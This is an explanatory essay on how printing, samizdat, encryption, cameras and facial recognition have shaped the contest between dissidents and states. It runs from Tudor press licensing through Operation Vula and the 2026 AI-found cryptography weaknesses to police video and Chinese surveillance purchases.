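English monarchs gave printers a financial reason to enforce the rules, which was cheaper than an inquisition or a ban. In 1557 Queen Mary I granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. With a few exceptions, the charter allowed only the company's members to print in England. In return, its officers searched workshops and seized illegal books and presses.

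A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to print it. This gave him his own reason to hunt for secret presses, since a printer of seditious works might also pirate his best-selling almanac. The Crown therefore got motivated enforcers at little cost to itself. It also made printing easier to control by concentrating it in a few places. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and required Church officials to approve most books before publication.

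Licensing depended on a government strong enough to enforce it. In 1641, as the country moved towards civil war, Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced the rules. Pamphlet publishing surged, and over two decades one London bookseller, George Thomason, collected about 22,000 pamphlets and newspapers. Parliament restored licensing under its own control in 1643. The poet John Milton attacked the new system the following year in *Areopagitica*, with little immediate effect.

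After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 gave press licensing a new legal basis. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the government's surveyor of the press, raided the shop of a London printer, John Twyn, and found him printing a book that defended rebellion. The authorities executed Twyn a few months later.

The act lapsed in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it. Opposition to censorship on principle was only part of the reason. The philosopher John Locke objected to censorship, but he also complained that the Company's monopoly made good editions of classical authors scarce and expensive. The monopoly had made policing cheap, but Members of Parliament disliked it, along with the searches and the law's vague wording.

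New newspapers appeared in London within months, and printers set up in provincial towns. The government could still prosecute people for seditious libel, meaning published criticism that undermined its authority, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. But it now had to act after publication, when readers already had the text.

### What people could do without a press

Licensing never covered everything people wrote. Coşgel and colleagues cite the historian Harold Love, who found that subversive texts circulated mainly in handwriting for centuries after printing arrived. Soviet dissidents later had to copy texts themselves too, because the state controlled every legal press and kept photocopiers under guard.

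Soviet dissidents evaded censorship through samizdat, or "self-publishing". A typist put several sheets of thin paper into a typewriter with carbon paper between them, then passed the copies to friends, some of whom retyped them. If each typing gave six legible copies and every reader retyped the text, the fourth round would produce 1,296 copies. That is more than the print run of Plato in the 1480s, but it would require typing the whole text 259 times, and every typist would risk arrest.

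The best-known samizdat periodical, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, began in Moscow in April 1968. It reported searches, trials and prison conditions in a deliberately dry style, and ran to more than 60 issues by the early 1980s. Readers with news gave it to whoever had supplied their copy, and it was passed back up the distribution chain to the editors, so most contributors didn't know who the editors were.

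The KGB could still trace copies from one person to the next. Police arrested the *Chronicle*'s first editor, Natalya Gorbanevskaya, in 1969, and the authorities confined her to a psychiatric hospital. In late 1972 the KGB threatened to arrest people each time a new issue came out, and the *Chronicle* stopped for more than a year before its editors resumed it. In 1973 KGB officers questioned a woman who had typed *The Gulag Archipelago*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet labour camps, and found a hidden copy. But another copy was already abroad, and Solzhenitsyn told his publisher in Paris to publish it.

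Much of samizdat's reach came from abroad, as with the French books printed in Holland. Western radio stations such as Radio Liberty read the texts aloud to Soviet listeners and reached far more people than typists could. Inside the country, samizdat preserved evidence and connected dissidents with one another, but it did not produce a mass movement. Large print runs of banned books began only after Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed censorship in the late 1980s. In 1989 the Moscow journal *Novy Mir*, which then printed more than a million copies of each issue, published chapters of *The Gulag Archipelago*.

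## Has public access to strong encryption protected dissidents?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long secret number, can read it. An officer who found a Soviet samizdat text could read it, but he could not have read an encrypted one without the key. Until the 1970s governments held most of the expertise, and most other people had no practical way to use encryption. The sender and receiver needed the same key, so somebody had to carry it from one to the other beforehand. Embassies had couriers for this, but a dissident who wanted to write to a foreign journalist usually did not.

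### How strangers can agree on a secret

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two people to agree on a secret key without a courier. Suppose Ana, the student in the earlier example, wants to write to Ben, a journalist abroad whom she has never met, and the police record everything they send each other.

Ana and Ben openly agree on two numbers, 5 and 23. Ana secretly chooses 7. She multiplies seven 5s together to get 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 17. Ben secretly chooses 3. He multiplies three 5s together to get 125, divides by 23 and sends Ana the remainder, 10. Ana now multiplies seven of Ben's 10s together, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. Ben does the same with three of Ana's 17s and also gets 14. The answers match because each has in effect multiplied twenty-one 5s together. They can use 14 as their key,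 though neither of them sent it.

The police have seen 5, 23, 17 and 10. To find the key, they must work out how many 5s Ana multiplied to get a remainder of 17. With numbers this small, they could try every possibility in a minute. Real systems of this type often replace 23 with a number more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer finish the search in a useful time.

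A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a related system, called public-key encryption, in which each person has two keys. Ben can publish one, which anyone can use to lock a message to him, and keep the other secret, which unlocks it.

This exchange is secure only if Ana can be sure that the number she received came from Ben. An officer who controls the line could agree on one key with Ana and another with Ben, then read each message before passing it on. The messaging app Signal lets two users rule this out by comparing a string of digits in person, but few people do this.

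### From government secret to free software

British intelligence discovered public-key encryption before academics did. James Ellis, who worked for the signals agency GCHQ, realised in 1970 that people could communicate secretly without first sending a key by courier, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but this delayed public knowledge of the method by only three or four years because academics discovered the same mathematics independently.

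The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, could not easily control academics either. In 1977 one of its employees warned the engineers' professional body that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. Hellman presented the work at a conference anyway.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, used the new methods to write a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to keep messages readable for the government. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so the authorities investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could legally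 take abroad and scan back into a computer.

American software companies had to sell foreigners weaker encryption, generally with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use would have taken the same machines about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

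In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to the police, with a checksum meant to prevent tampering. But the checksum had only 16 binary digits, which allow 65,536 combinations. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a caller's computer could try fake blocks and find one that passed the check in about 42 minutes. The caller could then use the NSA's cipher without giving the police access.

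The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper probably failed more because people had alternatives. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that Washington could tap, and Americans could get encryption for free. *Programmers foil wiretaps* (1995), a newspaper story, reported that three West Coast programmers planned to release software that turned an ordinary PC into an encrypted phone, as the Senate was debating new wiretap powers for the FBI. The administration abandoned Clipper and, in 2000, relaxed most of the export rules. Encryption software was harder to control than printing had been in Venice, where censors could inspect a few shops, because anyone with a copy of PGP could make another for free.

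### The ANC's secret line to South Africa

The African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement that fought white minority rule in South Africa, is the best-documented example of a challenger using encryption against a capable police force. Its leaders were in exile, mostly in Lusaka, Zambia, and struggled to reach their members at home. Before the late 1980s, a message to Zambia often took a month, and the answer took another, according to Hack_Curio's *Operation Vula*. The ANC's journal later blamed this for the weakness of its underground, saying that "poor communications had determined the shape of our struggle" (quoted in *The usability of anti apartheid encryption*, 2015).

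ANC members already had an unbreakable code, the one-time pad. The sender combines each letter of the message with a random letter from a pad, the receiver reverses the process with an identical pad, and both destroy the page. If the letters are truly random and nobody reuses them, no amount of computing power can recover the message, because every possible message of that length fits the scrambled text equally well. But encrypting a long report by hand took many hours or even days, according to *Operation Vula communications security* (2016).

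Two exiles in London, Tim Jenkin and Ronnie Press, automated it with personal computers. Jenkin had been an underground operative in Cape Town and had escaped from prison in Pretoria. The two could have bought an encryption product, but many commercial ones of the time were insecure by design, according to the website *Operation Vula*, and Western governments that supported South Africa had an interest in keeping them that way.

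Their system went into service in 1988 as part of Operation Vula, a plan to smuggle ANC leaders and weapons into the country. An operative typed a report on a laptop, and a program combined it with random numbers from a floppy disk. A modem turned the result into tones, which the operative recorded on a cassette and played over a public telephone to London. Jenkin deciphered the message there with a matching disk and sent it on to Lusaka. A Dutch flight attendant smuggled in some of the equipment, according to Beautiful Trouble's *Hacking apartheid*. From 1989 the system also carried messages between the ANC's president, Oliver Tambo, and Nelson Mandela, who was in prison and talking to the government about a settlement. Mandela's lawyer carried the text in and out of the prison.

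The ANC did this without public-key encryption, which was first published in 1976. As Toupin points out in *From Dream to Reality*, a one-time pad needs a secret that both sides share in advance. A floppy disk held enough random numbers to encrypt a few hundred pages, and then a courier had to bring another. So Vula is better evidence that cheap computers and disciplined couriers protected dissidents than that public-key encryption did.

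The police discovered Vula in July 1990, apparently without breaking the code. They raided premises in Durban and found records of messages to Lusaka. One officer said that an ANC member had betrayed the operation, while the ANC maintained that the police had found it by chance. Prosecutors charged nine people with terrorism, but all the operatives had received indemnity by mid-1991. Police murdered two captured members and threw their bodies in a river.

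The historian Stephen Ellis admired Vula more than anything else the ANC organised, but thought it came too late to have much effect on the negotiations that ended apartheid. Sanctions, strikes and mass protest had already pushed the government towards talks. Vula was still valuable because it let the exiles and Mandela coordinate during those talks.

### How encryption reached ordinary users

PGP was hard to use, so only enthusiasts adopted it. In 1999 the computer scientists Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with it. Most failed, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted.

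Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, met the same problem in December 2012, when he wrote anonymously to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and asked him to install PGP so that they could talk safely. Greenwald found it too complicated and put it off. Snowden then turned to the film-maker Laura Poitras, who already used PGP, and through her got the agency's documents to the press. Snowden and Poitras had never met and had to keep a secret from the world's best-equipped eavesdropper, which is the situation Diffie and Hellman's method was made for. The leak led Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015.

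Messaging apps later removed the effort of using encryption by having phones exchange the keys automatically. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone encrypts a message and only the receiver's phone can decrypt it, so the company that runs the app has no readable copy to hand over. WhatsApp finished adding this for about a billion users in April 2016, using a design from the developers of Signal, and Facebook Messenger made it the default from late 2023. Telegram, which many protest movements have used, does not encrypt ordinary chats end to end and does not offer end-to-end encryption for groups.

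Encryption now helps dissidents partly because it is so common. Finding PGP on a computer in 1993 might have been enough to make a policeman suspicious, but police today can infer almost nothing about a phone's owner from finding WhatsApp on it.

### Ways round encryption that reach many people at once

Governments rarely try to break good encryption. They go round it, and the cost of each additional target varies enormously between methods.

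Selling rigged cipher machines is the cheapest method on record for reading encrypted traffic, and it even made money. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for about $5.75 million. The firm sold machines to more than 120 governments over the years, and many of the machines were rigged so that the owners of the firm could read the traffic. The CIA kept the business going until 2018, and journalists revealed the full story in 2020. Crypto AG harmed no dissident directly, because these customers were states, but the case shows that Jenkin was right to build his own system. Dissidents now have some protection against such rigging, because Signal publishes its code and outside experts can inspect it.

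Collecting metadata also costs very little per person, because the companies that run networks and apps already handle it. WhatsApp cannot read a message but can see who sends it to whom, and US investigators with a court order can get those details almost in real time. Some apps are designed to keep less. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal's developers in 2016, they could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. Even so, a phone company can often tell that somebody uses Signal, and it has location records whichever app that person uses.

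A government can also order a company to remove the protection. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups anywhere in the world. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than build the access. In August American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but in October reports emerged of a second order, limited to British users. Once a company has built such access, the state needs little more than paperwork to target another person. The greater harm is to everyone else, because thieves and foreign spies may find a way to use the same access. In 2024 Chinese hackers got into American phone companies, including systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised the public to use encrypted messaging.

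If a company will not cooperate, a government can block its app. When Russia tried to block Telegram in 2018, it disabled millions of internet addresses, many of which belonged to unrelated businesses, while Telegram kept working. The government gave up in 2020. By 2025 it had installed filtering equipment inside internet providers' networks and could block services more precisely. That August it restricted WhatsApp and Telegram calls, and from September it required new phones to come with Max, a Russian messaging app without end-to-end encryption. In February 2026 it blocked WhatsApp altogether and began slowing Telegram.

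Once the equipment is in place, blocking an app costs almost nothing per person, and it doesn't require shutting down the whole internet. But blocking doesn't give the police any messages to read unless people switch to an app like Max, and it annoys people who only wanted to call their families. Russian soldiers and pro-war bloggers, who relied on Telegram, were among those who complained. Their complaints fit Shirky's argument about banning popular tools, but the Russian government still went ahead.

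### Ways that cost something for every target

Spyware gets around encryption by reading messages on the phone itself, where they are decrypted. The best-known example is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Some versions infect a phone without any action by its owner. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced a Pegasus infection to the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. Once the spyware was on his phone, encryption no longer protected the WhatsApp messages he exchanged with Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered that October.

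According to a price list that *The New York Times* reported in 2016, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on the first ten iPhones, or $115,000 per phone including installation. A hundred more cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. Democracies have bought such tools too. In 2022 Citizen Lab identified at least 65 people connected with Catalonia, many of them supporters of independence from Spain, who had been targeted with Pegasus or a similar product.

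Police can instead seize a phone and unlock it. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside firm about $900,000, according to Senator Dianne Feinstein, to unlock one mass shooter's iPhone. Two years later an American company was selling police a box called GrayKey that unlocked 300 iPhones for $15,000, or $50 each. The price depends on the model and on how recently Apple or Google has fixed the flaws that such tools use. Forcing the owner to unlock the phone with threats or beatings may cost even less. Either way, officers must first find the person and get the phone, which takes time and usually alerts the target. Apps that automatically delete messages limit what officers find.

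Encryption only keeps a message from people outside the conversation, so states can still use informers, the oldest method of learning what dissidents say. East Germany's secret police had about 189,000 informers in 1989, along with 91,000 staff, in a country of some 16 million. Recruiting and supervising an informer takes months of an officer's time, but large group chats can make informing easy. A movement that wants recruits has to let strangers in, and any one of them can photograph everything the other members write. Police can also use a member's own access. During Hong Kong's protests in June 2019, they arrested the administrator of a Telegram group with more than 20,000 members at his home and had him unlock his phone.

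### Does encryption force governments to choose their targets?

Supporters of encryption often argue that it turns mass surveillance into targeted surveillance. If police can no longer read everyone's messages off a cable, they must decide whom to hack, arrest or infiltrate. The prices above support this for the content of messages. At $8,000 a phone, reading the messages of 100,000 protesters would cost $800 million. But NSO offered 20 extra phones for $250,000, which almost any state can afford, so encryption protects a movement's organisers much less than its ordinary members. To some extent, reading people's messages has become like the KGB's bugging of flats, which was worth the expense only for important people.

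The argument fails for metadata, which governments can still collect on everyone. They can also use metadata to pick the 20 phones worth hacking. And getting access to a company's backups or hacking its servers can expose all its users at once.

EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging for about €1,000, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription. French police got into its servers in Roubaix and, in 2020, used them to put software on customers' phones that copied their messages. By June 2023, according to Europol, the operation had yielded 115 million conversations from more than 60,000 users and led to 6,558 arrests. Authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million. British police said they had averted more than 200 threats to life.

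The police case against unrestricted encryption rests on conversations like these, in which people arranged murders and shipments of cocaine. Police argue that a judge who can authorise a search of a house should also be able to authorise a search of a message. A company that cannot read messages also cannot scan them for images of child abuse. Better protection for dissidents does not cancel these losses. But the EncroChat operation shows that police can sometimes get the evidence without a law that weakens encryption for everybody. Their success depended on the firm's central servers and on customers whom the police considered overwhelmingly criminal. Doing the same to WhatsApp would expose a large part of the world's population. Defence lawyers objected that even EncroChat was mass surveillance, because the police copied everyone's messages first and looked for suspects afterwards.

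Causal studies of encryption's political effects are scarce. Economists could compare cities with and without a printing press, but WhatsApp switched on end-to-end encryption for nearly all its users at about the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. People in the most danger are also the most likely to choose Signal, so a simple comparison might find that Signal users get arrested more often, even if the app protects them. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of encryption from that of a convenient group chat, and nobody can count the arrests that encryption prevented. The evidence therefore consists of cases like Vula and Snowden, and the prices governments pay to get round encryption. It strongly suggests that encryption protects individual conversations, but provides little information about whether movements that use it win more often.

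### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on the mathematics of cryptography that its researchers had found with one of the company's AI models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures. Another worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data once two people share a key. Neither affected any system in use.

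The next results concerned the planned replacement for today's encryption. A large quantum computer would break Ana and Ben's calculation. Such a machine uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. No one has publicly built one large enough, but the US standards agency, NIST, has already issued "post-quantum" standards designed to resist it. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe that certain lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, are extremely hard even for quantum computers.

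On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by one of its models, on some of these lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judges the attack far short of a threat to the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Against them, it needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Even 10^301 quantum operations would be far too few. The attack matters because it shows that enlarging each component of the lattice would increase security more slowly than experts had thought. The two standards reach higher security by adding components of a fixed size, so it is unclear whether the discovery will ever help anyone break them.

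CIRG expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also advises combining methods based on different mathematics so that one discovery doesn't expose everything. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to switch faster.

A different set of discoveries may matter more to dissidents. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had found problems with "some cryptography currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These were unrelated to the lattice papers and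 did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have not published their methods, have restricted access to the findings, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

According to the Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA responded by asking for the research to stop, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused it, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement did not mention a pause. Reuters' sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant code-breaking results first. Those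 would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the controls would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

GCHQ's experience in the 1970s supports Soghoian over the long run, but a few years of secrecy can be enough to hurt people. The NSA breaks codes as well as making them. If such an agency learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could read messages in bulk until the public found out, and ordinary members of a movement would lose the main protection encryption gives them. So far, though, the NSA has advised people to adopt new encryption, which makes their messages harder for the NSA to read too.

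Switching to a new encryption method cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a guide from the anoni.net community, names this as the risk ordinary users should watch for, and adds that Signal and current browsers mostly guard against it. Signal introduced post-quantum protection in 2023. If a government stored a protest group's encrypted messages in 2019 and later learns to break the older method, it will be able to read every name in them.

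## Do cheap cameras restrain states or help them identify people?

Unlike encryption, which hides what challengers say to one another, a camera records whoever is in front of it, whether an officer beating a protester or the protester running away. Video restrains officials only if somebody records the abuse, enough people see the recording and believe it, and somebody with authority punishes those responsible. Cheap cameras have made abuse easy to record and have often made accounts of it easier to believe. Punishment still depends mostly on who controls the prosecutors and the evidence.

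### Rodney King and George Floyd

In March 1991 George Holliday, a Los Angeles plumber, filmed from his balcony as police officers beat Rodney King, a black motorist who had led them on a car chase. Officers hit King with batons more than 50 times. Holliday had owned his camcorder for only a few weeks, and most American households didn't have one, so the recording was largely luck.

Holliday called the local police station, learned nothing, and took the tape to a television station, KTLA. Networks soon showed it around the world. A commission led by the lawyer Warren Christopher later doubted that the police would have investigated without the tape, because the officers had filed a false report and King's brother had tried to complain without success.

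At the 1992 trial of four Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King, the jury interpreted the videotape differently from most people who had seen it. Defence lawyers played it slowly, sometimes frame by frame, and a police expert testified that the blows were responses to King's movements. The jury, which had no black members, acquitted the officers on every charge but one, on which it could not agree. More than 50 people died in the riots that followed. Federal prosecutors then tried the same officers for violating King's civil rights, and a second jury convicted two of them, who were each sentenced to 30 months in prison.

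The tape also contributed to changes in the law. Los Angeles voters limited how long a police chief could serve, and in 1994 Congress let the Justice Department sue police forces that repeatedly violated people's rights.

By May 2020 about four in five American adults had a smartphone. That month, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes while several bystanders filmed. The police department's first statement was headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction" and did not mention the kneeling. The police chief later testified that he had first watched footage from a city surveillance camera, which showed the officers from behind, and noticed nothing remarkable. A resident then alerted him to a video that 17-year-old Darnella Frazier had posted on Facebook.

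The city fired Chauvin and three colleagues the next day. In 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder, and the judge sentenced him to 22 and a half years. The other three also went to prison. Frazier's video was crucial, but the prosecution also had the officers' body-camera footage and testimony from medical experts, several eyewitnesses and Chauvin's former police chief. Convictions like this are rare. American police shot and killed roughly 1,000 people a year for much of the period between 2005 and early 2021. Over that whole period, the criminologist Philip Stinson counted about 140 officers charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings, and fewer than 50 convictions.

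Millions of people protested after Floyd's death, and many states restricted chokeholds. But a federal bill that would have made it easier to sue individual officers passed the House of Representatives twice and never the Senate. Fatal police shootings rose from about 1,000 in 2019 to more than 1,100 in 2023, according to *The Washington Post*'s count.

The King video helped give the Justice Department the legal power to investigate police departments, but a later administration could decline to use it. The department used that power to investigate the Minneapolis police, and in January 2025 the city agreed to reforms that a federal judge would supervise. Four months later a new administration asked the court to drop the agreement, and the judge did so. A separate agreement with the state of Minnesota survived.

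### Two killings in Minneapolis in January 2026

The next Minneapolis cases involved federal officers. On 7 January 2026, during a large immigration operation, Jonathan Ross, an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good in her car. Federal officials said she had tried to run agents down. Bystander video contradicted this, according to MPR News' *Renee Good's family files civil lawsuits against U.S., federal agents* (2026), and witnesses said agents had given her conflicting orders about whether to stay or go.

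Shortly after nine in the morning on 24 January, Border Patrol officers killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. By 11:31 the Department of Homeland Security had said that he approached officers with a handgun, violently resisted when they tried to disarm him, and looked like someone who wanted to "massacre law enforcement".

FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) compared this account with what several news organisations had found in bystanders' videos. Pretti had a permit to carry the gun in his waistband, but the videos showed only a phone in his hand, and he appeared to be filming the officers. Agents pushed another person over, pepper-sprayed Pretti and forced him to the ground as he appeared to resist. An agent took the gun from him, and less than a second later, according to *The Washington Post*'s analysis, the first of what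 appeared to be ten shots was fired.

FactCheck.org cautioned that the videos might have missed something that happened earlier. Nine months later, no footage had emerged of Pretti brandishing a weapon or attacking agents in the moments before they killed him, according to the Associated Press' *Alex Pretti's parents say federal government is shielding agents* (2026).

Recording and publicity worked about as well as they could have. The killings caused national outrage, and the operation ended in February, after thousands of agents had left the state. The videos probably contributed, though nobody can separate their effect from the effect of the protests already under way.

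Punishing the officers was harder, because the federal government held much of the evidence and suggested that state prosecutors had no jurisdiction over its officers. Minnesota sued for access in March, but federal officials began to cooperate only after they wanted the state's evidence in another case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026). State prosecutors had charged another ICE agent, Christian Castro, with assault and falsely reporting a crime over a 14 January shooting that wounded Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis. When federal officials asked for the evidence against Castro, the state offered to exchange it for the evidence on Good and Pretti.

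In July the federal government handed over hard drives containing statements and body-camera video, along with Good's car. The county's chief prosecutor said, "now we have all the evidence". But by October federal prosecutors had disclosed they were no longer sharing evidence, and the state was still seeking the officers' phones and recordings of key interviews. By mid-July at least nine people had died in the nationwide immigration campaign, and prosecutors had charged nobody over those deaths.

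Castro does face charges, although his victim survived. Federal prosecutors considered and rejected civil rights charges against him, according to MPR News' *Feds decline to charge ICE agent in Minneapolis shooting* (2026). But they charged him with making false statements about the shooting, and he pleaded not guilty in September, according to Hunter's *ICE agent pleads not guilty to making false statements about Minneapolis shooting* (2026).

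Floyd's killer worked for a city whose leaders turned against him, in a state whose attorney general prosecuted him. In 2026 the employer of the agents involved in Pretti's death defended them and controlled much of the evidence. There were at least as many videos of Pretti's death as of Floyd's, so cameras had little to do with the difference in outcome.

### Do body cameras change how police behave?

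If bystanders' cameras sometimes expose police abuse, a camera on every officer might prevent it. Many American cities bought body cameras after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown in 2014 and there was no video of the shooting. The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program* says Washington, DC, hoped the cameras would encourage better behaviour and provide useful evidence.

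Early results on police body cameras were encouraging. In 2012, researchers in Rialto, a small city in California, began choosing at random the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Over a year, the department's 54 front-line officers used force 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them. The difference is large, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time if the 25 incidents fell on the two kinds of shift by chance. The Rialto study was nevertheless the most commonly cited until a much larger one appeared, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*.

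David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned 2,224 police officers in Washington, D.C., to wear body cameras or go without, and reported the results in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). The differences between the two groups in use of force, complaints, other police activities and court outcomes were all very small and statistically insignificant.

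The trial is good evidence that giving a camera to one more officer in Washington would not have changed that officer's behaviour much, but it is weaker evidence about giving cameras to a whole force. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, and may have behaved as if they were being recorded too. The comparisons of cities with and without printing presses had the same limitation. The federal government had also supervised the Washington police's use of force years earlier, so a more violent force might have had more room to improve.

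Later reviews are slightly more favourable. In 2020 Cynthia Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies and found fewer complaints but no consistent effect on the use of force. In 2021 researchers connected with the University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated that body cameras cut complaints by about 17% and the use of force by nearly 10%. It is unclear whether complaints fell because officers behaved better or because people dropped them once they learned there was a video. Body cameras probably help a little in some places, but much less than their supporters expected.

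One possible reason is that officers often decide when to record. In trials across several police forces, Barak Ariel and colleagues found that use of force fell by 37% where officers kept their cameras on as instructed, and rose by 71% where officers chose when to switch them on. The researchers had not assigned officers to follow or ignore the instructions, so the forces that followed them may already have been better run.

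### Who controls the footage

Body cameras are cheap, but the police own the recordings and control access to them, and in many places they can delay releasing them while an investigation continues. In October 2014 a Chicago police officer, Jason Van Dyke, shot a 17-year-old, Laquan McDonald, 16 times. Police said McDonald had lunged at officers with a knife, but a camera on a police car had recorded him walking away. The city kept the video secret for 13 months and paid his family $5 million during that time. After a judge ordered the city to release the video, prosecutors charged Van Dyke with murder hours before the public saw it. In 2018 a jury convicted him of second-degree murder.

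Chicago police had video of the killing from the start, but the public did not. In Minneapolis in 2020, Frazier could post her video without asking anyone. Homeland Security said that several agents had body-camera video of Pretti's death, yet the public learned what had happened from bystanders' phones. Some places now limit how long police can wait to release video. Since 2020, Washington, D.C., has generally had to publish body-camera video within five business days when officers kill someone or use serious force.

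Bystanders can also lose their video if an officer takes the phone before they upload it. Livestreaming reduces this risk, but it needs a working network and immediately puts the faces of everyone filmed online.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

States also have far more cameras than any protest movement, but until recently the cameras were hard to use because somebody had to watch the footage. Facial recognition removes most of that work. A program converts each face into a list of numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists, and then searches a database for the closest match.

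In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied how local governments in China use facial recognition. They matched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. This gave them about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the province. To measure unrest, they used a database of news reports that listed 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

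Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) had about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter, its agencies signed roughly 0.7 extra facial recognition contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. These purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, and the increase later faded, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest.

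A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the economists used the weather as an instrumental variable. When protests break out elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder, affects whether people join in. A storm gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition, and the weather alone did not predict purchases. This method produced a larger estimate of about 1.2 to 1.3 extra contracts. Weather might still affect local budgets, but controlling for local income and government revenue barely changed the result.

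It is harder to establish whether the software reduces protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared cities where the weather was equally favourable for protest on days when people were protesting elsewhere. Unrest rose less in cities whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably does not just reflect how rich or modern a city was.

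The main weakness is that the unrest data come from news reports. If better surveillance also helped officials keep protests out of the news, some of the apparent decline in unrest would be a decline in reporting. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also don't claim that China is stable mainly because of AI.

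Police forces that had bought more of the software later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires were skilled desk staff. This suggests that the forces could monitor more people with less labour.

The contracts also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, such a firm had produced about ten more software products, a 49% increase, and many of the extra products were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting, though from a low base. Firms probably benefited from police data as well as the money. The study found no sign that other AI firms lost out.

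According to Coşgel and colleagues, the Ottoman sultans had to choose between wealth and control, whereas a Chinese official who buys facial recognition gets more control and may also help a local industry.

### Facial recognition at protests

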